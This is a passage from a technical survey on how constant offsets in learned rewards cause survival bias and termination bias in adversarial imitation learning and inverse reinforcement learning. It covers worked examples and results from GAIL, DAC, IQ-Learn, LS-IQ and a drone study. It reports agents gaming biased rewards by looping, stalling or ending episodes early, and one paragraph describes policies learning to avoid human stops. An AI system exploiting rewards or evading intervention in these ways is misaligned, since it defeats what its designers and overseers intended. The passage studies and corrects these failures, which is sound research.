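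Eisenstein and colleagues also show that comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. This matters when engineers combine several reward models. Suppose that one model scores two answers 7 and 5, and another scores them −3 and −1. A cautious rule that takes the lower score for each answer always follows the second model, simply because its scores are lower overall. The remedy is an additional penalty during training:

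η(r₁ + r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers in a comparison and η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls scores of 7 and 5 towards 1 and −1, which differ by the same amount and so predict the same preference. Models trained on separate labels for each answer, such as whether it is factually accurate, do not need this correction.

Training libraries now offer the penalty as an option. As of April 2025, TRL leaves it off by default, and Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation for the library recommends a weight of 0.01. EasyDeL turns it on by default with a weight of 0.1, which its documentation says prevents the rewards from drifting. Both libraries apply the penalty to scores for whole answers, so its use there is not evidence that centring is safe for rewards given at every step.

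### What sets the constant instead

When the data do not determine the offset, it depends on how the reward network is implemented. The final layer usually adds a constant term to every output. With clips of equal length, changing this term does not affect the Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparisons do not move it from its starting value. The average reward can still shift as other parts of the network change. If the final layer can only produce numbers between 0 and 1, the reward is never negative, whatever people preferred.

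Other methods set the constant more deliberately. Christiano and colleagues normalised the average reward to zero, and Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to choose among reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well. These rules yield a single reward function, but they do not show whether the expert would rather continue or stop.

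Standard checks can miss the resulting error. EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, ignores any constant difference between them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe this property in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* and say that adding a constant preserves the best policy. But it changes the best policy for the robot crossing the room, which receives −1 for each ordinary step and 10 for reaching the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the EPIC distance between the original and new reward functions is zero, but at γ = 0.99 wandering forever is now worth 100, while reaching the goal in three steps is worth 13.75.

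## Survival bias and termination bias in discriminator rewards

In adversarial imitation learning, an engineer settles much of the reward's level before any data arrive, by choosing the formula that converts the discriminator's output D into a reward. Three formulas are common. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

| Reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
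| log D | always negative | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

The rewards −log(1 − D), log D and log D − log(1 − D) all rise with D, so each gives a higher value to steps that look more like the expert's. GAIL originally used −log(1 − D), and AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), also called the neutral reward. Kostrikov and colleagues describe log D as a frequent choice for tasks with a penalty on every step. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, however, had not seen it in earlier papers and tested it as a natural option in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). Papers that define D the other way round write the positive reward, −log(1 − D), as −log D.

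When imitation is perfect, D = 1/2 and the neutral reward is zero at every step, but the positive reward is still 0.693 per step. At γ = 0.99, the positive reward gives a return of 6.6 for a 10-step episode and 43.9 for a 100-step episode, so an agent that already matches the expert can raise its return by prolonging the episode. By the offset formula, the constant 0.693 has the same effect as a penalty of 69.3 for ending the episode. The reward log D is −0.693 per step, which has the same effect as a bonus of 69.3 for ending it.

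### Loops under a positive reward

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated survival bias with a task that has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which takes two steps. The agent reaches the middle, goes back to the start once, and then follows the expert's route, which takes four steps in total.

For each kind of step, a fully trained discriminator outputs the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares:

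| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

Detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour delays the reward for reaching the goal by two steps, which costs the agent about 0.02. In exchange, the agent takes the first step a second time and gains 0.68. The detour would have the lower return only if γ were below about 0.73. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The comparison comes out the same.)

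Further training of the discriminator may not stop this. If the agent circles between the start and the middle forever, it never takes the step to the goal, so the discriminator's output for that step rises to 1 and −log(1 − D) grows without limit. In practice, as Jena and colleagues mention, programmers cap the reward by not letting 1 − D fall below some small number. If that number is 10⁻⁸, reaching the goal earns 18.4. Circling forever from the middle state is worth 34.5 at γ = 0.99, so the agent still does better by not finishing.

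Jena and colleagues made the argument more general in 2020. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert action. The alternation is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is at least R when γ² + γ ≥ 1, that is, when γ is at least about 0.618. This threshold does not depend on the length of the expert's path. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth 49.7R, and it would still be worth more than R if the agent could repeat an expert action only once every 69 steps, with no reward in between.

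This ideal discriminator is fixed, but experiments found the same failure with real discriminators, which change during training. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. An agent trained on −log(1 − D), with the usual zero reward after the episode ended, completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. Jena and colleagues tried the same reward on five grid-world tasks, using 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. Their agent succeeded in 3% of test episodes on the easiest task, an empty room with a goal square, and in none on the other four. Its episodes always ran until the time limit.

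The rules for ending an episode can also conceal a weakness in the learned reward. In Lunar Lander, the agent steers a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the episode normally ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) trained GAIL with a positive reward on ten human demonstrations. Under the normal rules it averaged 258 points, slightly more than the human expert's 254. When they changed the rules so that only a successful landing ended the episode, the average fell to −7. The normal rules had given the agent an incentive to avoid crashing that did not come from the demonstrations, because a crash cut off all further positive rewards.

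Landing also cut off the rewards, yet under the normal rules the agent landed. The rest of the reward can therefore outweigh survival bias, and the looping calculations do not predict what happens in every task. When Wang and colleagues removed all early endings, GAIL landed from some starting positions and hovered at the goal from others. They call the hovering survival bias too, but a constant in the reward cannot have caused it, because every episode now lasted until the time limit. Their measurements suggest that the agent hovered because GAIL's learned reward for switching off the engines after touchdown was only slightly higher than its reward for other actions.

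### Early exits under a negative reward

With log D as the reward, every step lowers the return. The agent can limit this penalty by behaving more like the expert or by taking fewer steps. If the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, both encourage it to get there. But if the agent can also end the episode by failing, and failing is quicker, it can incur a smaller penalty by failing than by imitating the expert.

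Without discounting, the return under log D is the logarithm of a product:

G = log D₁ + log D₂ + … = log(D₁ × D₂ × …)

Suppose the expert's route to the goal takes eight steps, and a pool of lava that ends the episode is two steps away. Copying the expert keeps D at 1/2 and returns −5.55. If D is 0.1 on each of the two steps towards the lava, walking into it returns −4.61, which is higher. The discriminator correctly scores both steps as unlike the expert's, but two large penalties still add up to less than eight small ones. The lava would be the worse choice only if D were below 0.0625 on those steps.

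The required D shrinks quickly as the expert's episodes get longer. A running robot has no goal to reach, and its episode ends early only if it falls. At γ = 0.99, copying an expert that runs forever gives a return of −69.3. Falling in two steps gives a higher return unless D is below about 10⁻¹⁵ on both steps.

In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Yawei Wang (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robots, using GAIL with five demonstrations per task. On a scale where 1 roughly matches the expert, log D scored 1.10 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Reacher, but no more than 0.02 on Ant, BipedalWalker, Hopper and Walker2d. Episodes have a fixed length in HalfCheetah and Reacher, while in the other four tasks they end when the robot falls. As one would expect from the offset formula, log D failed only in the tasks where the agent could shorten the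 episode.

### Why the neutral reward starts out negative

The neutral reward can be positive, but it becomes negative early in training, when the agent acts almost at random and the discriminator soon learns to tell it from the expert. If D is 0.05 on the agent's steps, each step earns −2.94. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents in this position commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Jena and colleagues, however, argue that the neutral reward avoids this problem.

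The average reward is in fact negative for as long as the agent differs from the expert. Write p for the share of a state-action pair among the agent's steps and q for its share among the expert's. A fully trained discriminator outputs D = q/(p + q), and the neutral reward becomes log(q/p). Its average over the agent's own steps is

Σ p log(q/p) = −KL(p, q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

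Suppose a task has only two kinds of step, A and B, and the expert's steps are 90% A. An agent whose steps are 10% A receives a reward of 2.20 for each A and −2.20 for each B, an average of −1.76. At 60% A, the average is −0.31, and it reaches zero only at 90%. The average penalty per step shrinks as the agent improves, but it is largest at the start, when the agent is least able to gain reward by imitating the expert. An agent that responds by ending its episodes after a few steps gets little practice in the later situations where it could have matched the expert.

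As in the traffic simulations, a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) took a simulated humanoid already trained on recordings of walking, stopped updating its policy, and retrained the discriminator. The discriminator very quickly learned to separate the humanoid's movements from the recordings perfectly. A neutral reward computed from such a discriminator would be strongly negative on every step, so the problem can return late in training if the discriminator receives too many updates.

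When Yawei Wang compared rewards using PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the agent's most recent attempts, the neutral reward did hardly better than log D where robots could fall. It scored close to zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and 0.32 on BipedalWalker, with results that varied widely between runs. It matched or nearly matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Reacher. With TD3, which also reuses older experience, the neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker, while log D failed with both algorithms. Some training methods can therefore succeed even when the reward is negative early in training.

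### Good scores without demonstrations

On the same six tasks, −log(1 − D) scored between 0.91 and 1.10. Wang concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than previously thought and that the bias towards ending episodes is much more common. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Four of the six robots need to stay upright, and a reward that favours long episodes helps them do so whether or not it reflects the demonstrations.

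Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect of such help by replacing the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every state-action pair. With −log(1 − D), the reward was then 0.693 at every step, and training used no demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached an episode reward of around 1,000. They reported that this was about a third of the expert's score, and it was more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations.

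Hopper's own scoring rule explains the number. The robot gets +1 for each step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still until the time limit would score about 1,000. The agent had apparently learned to stay up without learning to hop. A score of that size on Hopper is therefore no evidence that an imitation algorithm has learned anything from the expert. A score near the expert's is better evidence, because the robot also has to move forwards quickly to get it.

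Jena and colleagues ran the same check on their grid worlds. With a constant reward of −log 0.5, the agent never succeeded on any of the five tasks. With log 0.5, which is −0.693 at every step, it often did:

| Task | What ends the episode | Success with log 0.5 | Success with trained log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaching the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0.25 | 1.00 |
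| GoToDoor | opening any of four doors; only red counts | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| RedBlueDoors | opening the blue door; red must come first | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| DistShift | reaching the goal or touching lava | 0.65 | 0.85 |

In the Empty task, the demonstrations contributed nothing to the final success rate. An agent trained only to end the episode had to find the goal, because the episode could not end any other way. In RedBlueDoors, the constant penalty gave the agent no reason to open the red door first, and it never succeeded. The difference between the two columns roughly measures what the trained discriminator added, and it ranges from 0 to 0.83.

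In GoToDoor, the agent can succeed by accident. Jena and colleagues explain that the untrained reward sends it to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Their text therefore gives a success rate of 0.25, but their table gives 0.38. In DistShift, a constant penalty does not distinguish the goal from the lava, so the 0.65 success rate must come from the layout of the room or from what the agent happened to find first. Each figure is based on three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so moderate differences between tasks mean little.

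With a trained log D, the agent still failed in 7% to 17% of episodes on the three tasks where it could end the episode without completing the task, but it never failed on the two tasks where the episode could end only at the goal. These results are consistent with termination bias, but they also show that the learned part of the reward can overcome most of the bias when demonstrations are plentiful and episodes are short.

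The broadest evidence comes from Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot tasks while varying dozens of design choices. In five of the tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, so better agents had longer episodes. On these five, the positive reward −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. Its advantage disappeared when the algorithm also learned a reward for the absorbing state. Orsini and colleagues concluded that, without that addition, learning was driven largely by the reward's bias rather than by imitation of the expert.

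A positive reward does not guarantee success even on these favourable tasks. Wang tested e raised to the power D, which is always between 1 and about 2.72. It scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. Wang suspected that a reward of at least 1 for steps quite unlike the expert's had harmed early training. Using D itself as the reward, which can fall to zero, matched or exceeded the expert on all three tasks. Both formulas give higher rewards to the same steps, but the exponential one gives a robot a substantial reward just for staying up.

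The same attribution problem arises outside adversarial imitation. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that learn from a human expert who can stop them. Each stop ended the episode. In one test, the researchers set the additional training reward to zero throughout, but the policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed because it departed from its initial behaviour. Treating the stop as termination was enough to produce the effect, so the researchers treated it as truncation instead.

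These experiments mostly date from 2018 to 2021, but engineers still have to plan for survival bias. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, trained robot arms on tasks such as threading and assembling parts, where success ends the episode. They derived the reward from a policy fitted to demonstrations, without a discriminator, and this reward could be positive. To keep the robots from delaying success, they subtracted the highest reward in the demonstrations and clipped any positive values to zero. The resulting rewards were never positive, which suits a task that ends early only on success.

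## Learning a reward for the state after the end

Choosing a reward formula by its sign works only if the engineer already knows whether a good agent should finish early or keep going. Demonstrations often contain this information because they show when the expert finished. An algorithm can use it by including the time after the episode ends when it compares the agent with the expert, and by learning a reward for that time as it does for every other step.

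### The missing part of the occupancy measure

For an episode of T steps, the absorbing state contributes γ^T/(1 − γ) to the occupancy measure, and including it brings the total to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. A discriminator trained only on the steps before the end cannot detect whether the expert spends more or less time in the absorbing state than the agent does.

For the robot crossing the room at γ = 0.9, this share was 7.29 with three steps and 0.42 with thirty. If the expert takes three steps and the agent thirty, an ideal discriminator that includes the absorbing state outputs 7.29/(7.29 + 0.42), or about 0.95. The neutral reward for each step in the absorbing state is then about 2.8, so ending the episode is worth about 28, and the agent gains by getting there sooner. If the expert takes thirty steps and the agent three, the reward is about −2.8 per step and ending is worth about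 −28. If they take the same time, both are zero. The same formula can therefore reward or penalise ending, depending on what the expert did.

Including the absorbing state also turns a task that ends into one that never ends, so adding a constant to the reward cannot change the best policy. A perfect imitator trained on −log(1 − D) receives 0.693 on every step, before and after the end. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 69.3 however long the episode lasts, so it no longer gains by delaying the end. Ho and Ermon's infinite-horizon proof for GAIL then also applies to tasks that end.

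The three-state task, in which a detour earned more than the expert's direct route under the positive reward, shows the difference. With the absorbing state included and γ = 0.99, the discounted occupancies and ideal rewards are:

| Step | Expert's occupancy | Agent's occupancy | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 1 | 1.980 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| middle to start | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
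| middle to goal | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| absorbing state | 98.01 | 96.06 | 0.505 | 0.703 |

Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and summing gives 70.03 for the expert's route and 69.05 for the detour. The agent still gains 0.40 by repeating the first step, but it loses 1.37 by reaching the absorbing state two steps late.

An agent that circles forever does even worse by comparison. It never reaches the absorbing state, so the discriminator's output for that state rises towards 1. With the reward capped at 18.4, as in the earlier example, finishing earns 18.4 on the last step and on every step afterwards. Finishing is therefore worth about 1,842, compared with 34.5 for circling.

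*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes the same accounting error in contrastive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions lead to which goals from records of what followed its own actions. Suppose the agent spends 30% of its discounted future at the goal after a safe action. After a risky action it often crashes, so only 40% of the discounted future remains, and half of that is spent at the goal. A method that counts only the surviving part ranks the risky action higher, at 50% to 30%, although the agent actually spends only 20% of its full discounted future at the goal after that action. The paper corrects both the value estimates and the policy updates for the missing part of the future, using only a signal that the episode ended in failure. The corrections improved survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. These experiments used no expert and no learned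 reward, so they support the accounting but not any particular imitation method.

### How Discriminator-Actor-Critic treats the end

Kostrikov and colleagues put the idea into practice in their algorithm Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC. One half of DAC saves experience by reusing old transitions from a store called a replay buffer, which reduced the number of steps in the environment by a factor of ten on average. The other half deals with endings:

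1. Add one entry to every state vector. It is 0 in ordinary states. In the absorbing state it is 1 and all the other entries are 0, so the networks cannot confuse this state with an ordinary one.
2. When an episode terminates, make its last transition lead to the absorbing state and stop treating that transition as final.
3. Append one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself.
4. Do this to the expert's episodes and the agent's, and train the discriminator on both.
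5. Use the current discriminator to compute a reward for every transition drawn from the replay buffer, including those in the absorbing state. DAC uses the neutral reward.
6. Bootstrap through the end. The value of the last real step includes γ times the value of the absorbing state, which the algorithm learns like any other.

An episode that terminates at step T then has the return

r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

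from its last step onwards, where s_a is the absorbing state. The usual set-up keeps only the first term.

What can a discriminator learn about a state in which nothing happens? In the implementation that Orsini and colleagues tested, the action recorded in the absorbing state is always zero. The expert's absorbing transitions therefore look exactly like the agent's, and the discriminator can respond only to how often each source supplies them. If every episode terminates and adds one such transition, they make up 1/(T_E + 1) of the expert's data and 1/(T_A + 1) of the agent's, where T_E and T_A are the episode lengths. The ideal neutral reward is then

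r(s_a) = log((T_A + 1)/(T_E + 1))

If the expert takes 50 steps, the reward for the state after the end is −1.53 per step when the agent takes 10 steps and 1.37 when it takes 200. This agrees with Orsini and colleagues' description of the technique as encouraging episodes about as long as the demonstrations. The rewards differ in size from those the discounted occupancies would give, because one recorded transition stands for all later time, but they have the same signs.

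Both research groups kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations in their standard locomotion tasks, to make imitation harder. Because the reward for being finished depends on counts, absorbing transitions need to be thinned in the same proportion. If a 200-step demonstration is cut to 10 steps but keeps its one absorbing transition, that reward reaches zero when the agent's episodes last 10 steps instead of 200.

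In a task such as Hopper, an expert that hops until the time limit never terminates, so its demonstrations contain no absorbing transitions, and all of those in the agent's data come from falls. If the discriminator outputs 0.01 for the absorbing state, the agent receives −4.6 per step after termination, and at γ = 0.99 a fall adds about −455 to the agent's return. The demonstrations thus give the agent an incentive to stay upright, without an engineer having to choose a positive reward formula.

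The formula also suggests that the remedy is incomplete early in training. Suppose the expert's episodes last 200 steps and the discriminator easily recognises the agent's ordinary steps, giving them D = 0.05 and a neutral reward of −2.94. The state after the end has an equally low reward only once the agent's episodes have shrunk to about ten steps. While they are longer, ending still looks better than continuing. With the usual reward of zero after the end, ending would look better at every length. The learned reward therefore limits the collapse in this example but doesn't prevent it. Keeping the discriminator from becoming too accurate should also help, and DAC does this by penalising steep changes in the discriminator's output.

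### Bootstrapping or a formula

An algorithm could insert the absorbing state's value, r(s_a)/(1 − γ), directly instead of bootstrapping. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable than bootstrapping. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined DAC's treatment of endings with AIRL's discriminator and chose the direct formula for stability.

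The changing discriminator is a likely source of trouble with the formula. At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in r(s_a) immediately moves the return at the last step by 9.9. With bootstrapping, the same change affects the absorbing state's value gradually, which smooths out short-lived swings. But a bootstrapped value takes many updates to approach its final level, and until then the agent trains on a value too close to its initial one. Which problem is worse probably depends on how steady the discriminator is and how often episodes end. Arnob's algorithm also used a different reinforcement learning method from DAC, so the two reports don't directly contradict each other.

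### Tests on robot arms and running robots

DAC quickly learned the two robot-arm tasks on which the agent trained on −log(1 − D) had failed completely. It used the same 600 human demonstrations, which were recorded in virtual reality and were noisy and sometimes inefficient. This comparison may overstate what the absorbing state contributed, because DAC as published also replaces the positive reward with the neutral one, and that change alone removes part of the incentive to stall.

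In a further test that isolates the effect better, Kostrikov and colleagues put AIRL's discriminator into DAC and trained it with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They concluded that AIRL still needs this learned reward to prevent early termination, even though its own reward can be positive or negative.

Orsini and colleagues studied many more settings. They call an explicit absorbing state crucial wherever episodes vary in length. Adding one removed the positive reward's advantage and changed the ranking of the formulas. With demonstrations from trained agents, the neutral reward did best in every environment, and even log D was only slightly worse. The positive reward now lagged on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen.

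The choice of formula matters less once the absorbing state has a learned reward. That reward should remove performance differences caused by a constant offset, but the three formulas also differ in how strongly they penalise unusual behaviour, so the choice still matters. With an ideal discriminator, the neutral reward has no lower limit for steps the expert never takes, while −log(1 − D) falls to zero.

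### Methods that learn only a Q-function

More recent methods do without a discriminator. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, trained a single network to estimate Q(s, a) and derived both the policy and the reward from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes Q from a reward. For a fixed policy, the calculation also works backwards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state according to the same network, including a bonus for random actions, and E averages over the possible next states. This formula is called the inverse Bellman operator. In a task that never ends, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one, so an algorithm can search among Q-functions without representing the reward separately. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's, while a penalty keeps rewards from growing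 too large.

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 381 for DAC, 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363, DAC 1,438 and the expert 4,700. Learning a reward for the absorbing state evidently does not guarantee good imitation when data are this scarce.

Garg and colleagues also found that, on Hopper, the total reward IQ-Learn assigned to an episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the true total. Adding a constant to the reward at every step shifts the totals of equal-length episodes by the same amount, so the correlation between those totals cannot reveal such an offset. The result shows that IQ-Learn ranks Hopper episodes well, but not how its reward for falling compares with its reward for continuing.

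Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, examined that question. In their account, IQ-Learn handles the end of an episode with an indicator ν, which is 1 if the next state is terminal and 0 otherwise:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1 − ν)γE[V(s′)]

At the last step, the second term disappears, leaving r(s, a) = Q(s, a). IQ-Learn therefore makes the usual assumption that the time after the end has zero value, but an engineer might miss this because the method has no separate reward function.

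LS-IQ gives the end a value. Its starting point is the penalty in IQ-Learn's practical version, which applies to squared rewards on the expert's data and the agent's. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that, with this penalty, training amounts to a least-squares fit. It pulls the implied reward towards a fixed number r_max on the expert's steps and another, r_min, on the agent's:

r_max = 1/(2αc)  and  r_min = −1/(2(1 − α)c)

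where α is the weight on the expert's data and c the strength of the penalty. With α = 1/2 and c = 1, the targets are 1 and −1. Since these numbers are known in advance, so is the value of receiving one of them forever:

V(s_A) = r_A/(1 − γ)

Here s_A is the absorbing state, and r_A equals r_max for transitions from the expert's data and r_min for those from the agent's. At γ = 0.99 the two values are 100 and −100. LS-IQ inserts them into the inverse operator:

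r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[(1 − ν)V(s′) + νV(s_A)]

At the last step of an episode generated by the agent, IQ-Learn's operator pulls Q towards −1, while LS-IQ's pulls it towards −1 − 99 = −100. If continuing gives a reward of −0.1 per step for a long time, its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is −10, so an agent with the first value would prefer to end the episode and one with the second would prefer to continue.

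It may seem odd that one absorbing state has two values. If expert and agent both take the same last step, the least-squares fit settles between 100 and −100 according to how often each takes it:

Q = 100(d_E − d_A)/(d_E + d_A)

where d_E and d_A are the step's shares of the expert's and the agent's data. A last step that is three times as common among the expert's steps has a value of 50. When the shares are equal, the value is zero, just as the reward on ordinary steps is zero at a perfect match. LS-IQ therefore draws on the same information as DAC's discriminator, which is how often each side ends its episodes and where. Because the numbers r_max and r_min never change, the direct formula does not have the moving target that it has in DAC. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that using it leads to the same Q-function as bootstrapping.

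### Evidence for the corrected operator

Al-Hafez and colleagues first compared the operators on a small task. A point starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches the red. The agent did not reach the green area consistently with IQ-Learn's operator, but it solved the task with the corrected one.

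They then trained simulated robots on five demonstrations per task, or a hundred for Atlas, their new model of a full-sized humanoid robot. One variant of IQ-Learn did poorly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where robots often fall, but not on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes almost always run to their full length. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect it did poorly because the penalty for falling was too small. They expected a second variant to suffer less because it estimates the agent's return by treating every state the agent visits as a starting state, which lowers the rewards there. The original IQ-Learn experiments had used one variant or the other depending on the task, which may partly explain why this weakness had not been obvious.

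LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods overall, but it differs from IQ-Learn in several ways. It limits Q to the range that its fixed rewards allow, and it replaces bootstrapping on the expert's data with the single target r_max/(1 − γ). The second change raised performance considerably. It also gives the expert's final steps the right value automatically, so we cannot tell from the overall results how much the new operator contributed.

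An additional experiment on Humanoid separates these changes. It left out the single target for expert data and set the rewards to 2 and −2, which allows values of Q between −200 and 200. Al-Hafez and colleagues plotted each training run separately:

| Value for the absorbing state | Limit on Q | Average Q of steps that ended an episode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | −200 | learned the task |
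| no | yes | −2 to −6 | some runs failed |
| no | no | extremely large values | results varied widely between runs |

In the middle-row runs that failed, ordinary steps had an average Q close to or below that of the steps that ended an episode, so the robot had no incentive to avoid falling and did not learn to walk. In runs where ordinary steps kept a higher value, it learned even without the correction. Termination bias thus depended on where the values happened to settle, and setting the value of falling to −200 removed this dependence on chance.

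This evidence is weaker for the other robots. Al-Hafez and colleagues chose Humanoid for the experiment because Walker2d and Hopper were too easy for the effects to show. If removing the correction makes no visible difference to LS-IQ on those two, a wrong value at the end may not be the main reason IQ-Learn struggled there.

### Drones among trees

In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) applied LS-IQ to a drone that flies between obstacles at about 7 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the drone receives a small depth image, its speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal, and it plans ten points to fly through. An episode ends when the drone hits something or reaches the goal, so training constantly involves the value of the state after the end.

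Kim and colleagues made two changes to the treatment of endings that helped. Training was often unstable when the algorithm bootstrapped through the absorbing state, so they computed that state's value directly. They also found that the symmetric rewards of 2 and −2 gave the drone high rewards for ending an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, so they lowered the reward for the expert's absorbing state to 0 and kept −2 for the agent's. At their discount factor of 0.99, this lowered the value of the expert's absorbing state from 200 to 0 and left the agent's at −200.

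In simulated woods, with the goal 60 metres ahead, the drone flew an average of 64 metres among sparse trees and 40 metres among the densest. A version with the original treatment, but the same network and other settings, flew 40 and 19 metres. But that version bootstrapped through the end, whereas Al-Hafez and colleagues used the direct formula, so the comparison is not with LS-IQ as published. It also doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more.

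The second change reintroduces a preference that does not come from the demonstrations. The least-squares calculation now gives a value of about −100 to a last step that expert and agent take equally often, while an ordinary step on which they match still has a reward of zero. The drone is therefore penalised for ending its flight even when it does so exactly as the expert does. That suits a task in which most of a beginner's episodes end in a crash, but it amounts to choosing an offset by hand.

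It may also have influenced how the drone flew outdoors. The expert flew at a constant 7 metres per second, but the trained drone slowed down before obstacles and sped up afterwards. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the intention to avoid collisions. A heavy penalty for ending an episode would also make a drone cautious, whatever it had learned from the expert. Either way, the drone flew well, reaching 8.8 metres per second in a dense stand of trees without a collision.

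### What the method requires

Learning a reward for the absorbing state requires an environment that distinguishes true terminations from time-outs. DAC changes an episode only if its last state is terminal, so recording time-outs as terminations gives DAC false evidence about when the expert chose to stop.

The demonstrations must also include endings. Kim and colleagues sampled about 60 short paths from each complete flight, which left many episodes without a beginning or an end. They list this as a limitation of their method because inverse reinforcement learning works best with complete episodes. A fragment from the middle of a flight contains no information about how the expert finished, so it doesn't help in learning a reward for the absorbing state.

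The agent also needs the same means of ending an episode as the expert had. In two tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, opening a door and hammering a nail, the human demonstrators decided when the task was done. The agent could not end an episode itself, so its episodes always lasted 200 steps, while some demonstrations were shorter and some longer. Orsini and colleagues note that the agent may therefore be unable to match the human behaviour exactly. The positive reward did best on these two tasks, which they tentatively attribute to its finite penalty for any mismatch.

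The large values at the end are another difficulty. With rewards between −2 and 2 and γ = 0.99, the network must output −200 for a step that ends in a fall and still distinguish between ordinary actions whose values may differ by less than 1. A 1% error in the value of the fall is as large as the biggest reward on a single step. At γ = 0.999, the value would be −2,000. Limiting Q to its possible range, as LS-IQ does, keeps estimates from diverging but does not make the range smaller.

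All of these methods send every episode to the same absorbing state, so the reward learned there is the same whether a drone has arrived or crashed.

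## Rewards of both signs, and tasks that can end in success or failure

In 2020, Jena and colleagues argued against using the shared absorbing state. They argued that the neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), removes survival bias and termination bias by itself, because it penalises steps that don't resemble the expert's and rewards those that do. Adopting it means changing one line of code. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the neutral reward for both GAIL and AIRL because the other two formulas are biased.

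### The argument with an ideal discriminator

Jena and colleagues consider an oracle discriminator that gives R for the expert's action in each state and −R for any other action. They assume that every state has exactly one expert action and that the expert never loops.

Take an agent one step from the goal. The expert's action finishes the task and earns R. To stay in the episode, the agent has to take a wrong action, then an expert action to get back, then another wrong one, and so on:

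−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0.99 this loop is worth −0.50R, and it is worth less than R for every discount factor. With the oracle that gave zero for wrong actions, the corresponding loop was worth 49.7R.

The argument against leaving early is similar. Suppose the agent copies the expert at first and then steps into lava. That step earns −R instead of R, and the agent also loses every later reward of R. On a ten-step path without discounting, the expert earns 10R, while an agent that copies two steps and then enters the lava earns 2R − R = R.

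### Loops that the argument leaves out

The looping calculation assumes that one right action undoes one wrong action. Without discounting, a loop has a positive total reward whenever it contains more expert actions than wrong ones, and such loops exist even in an empty room.

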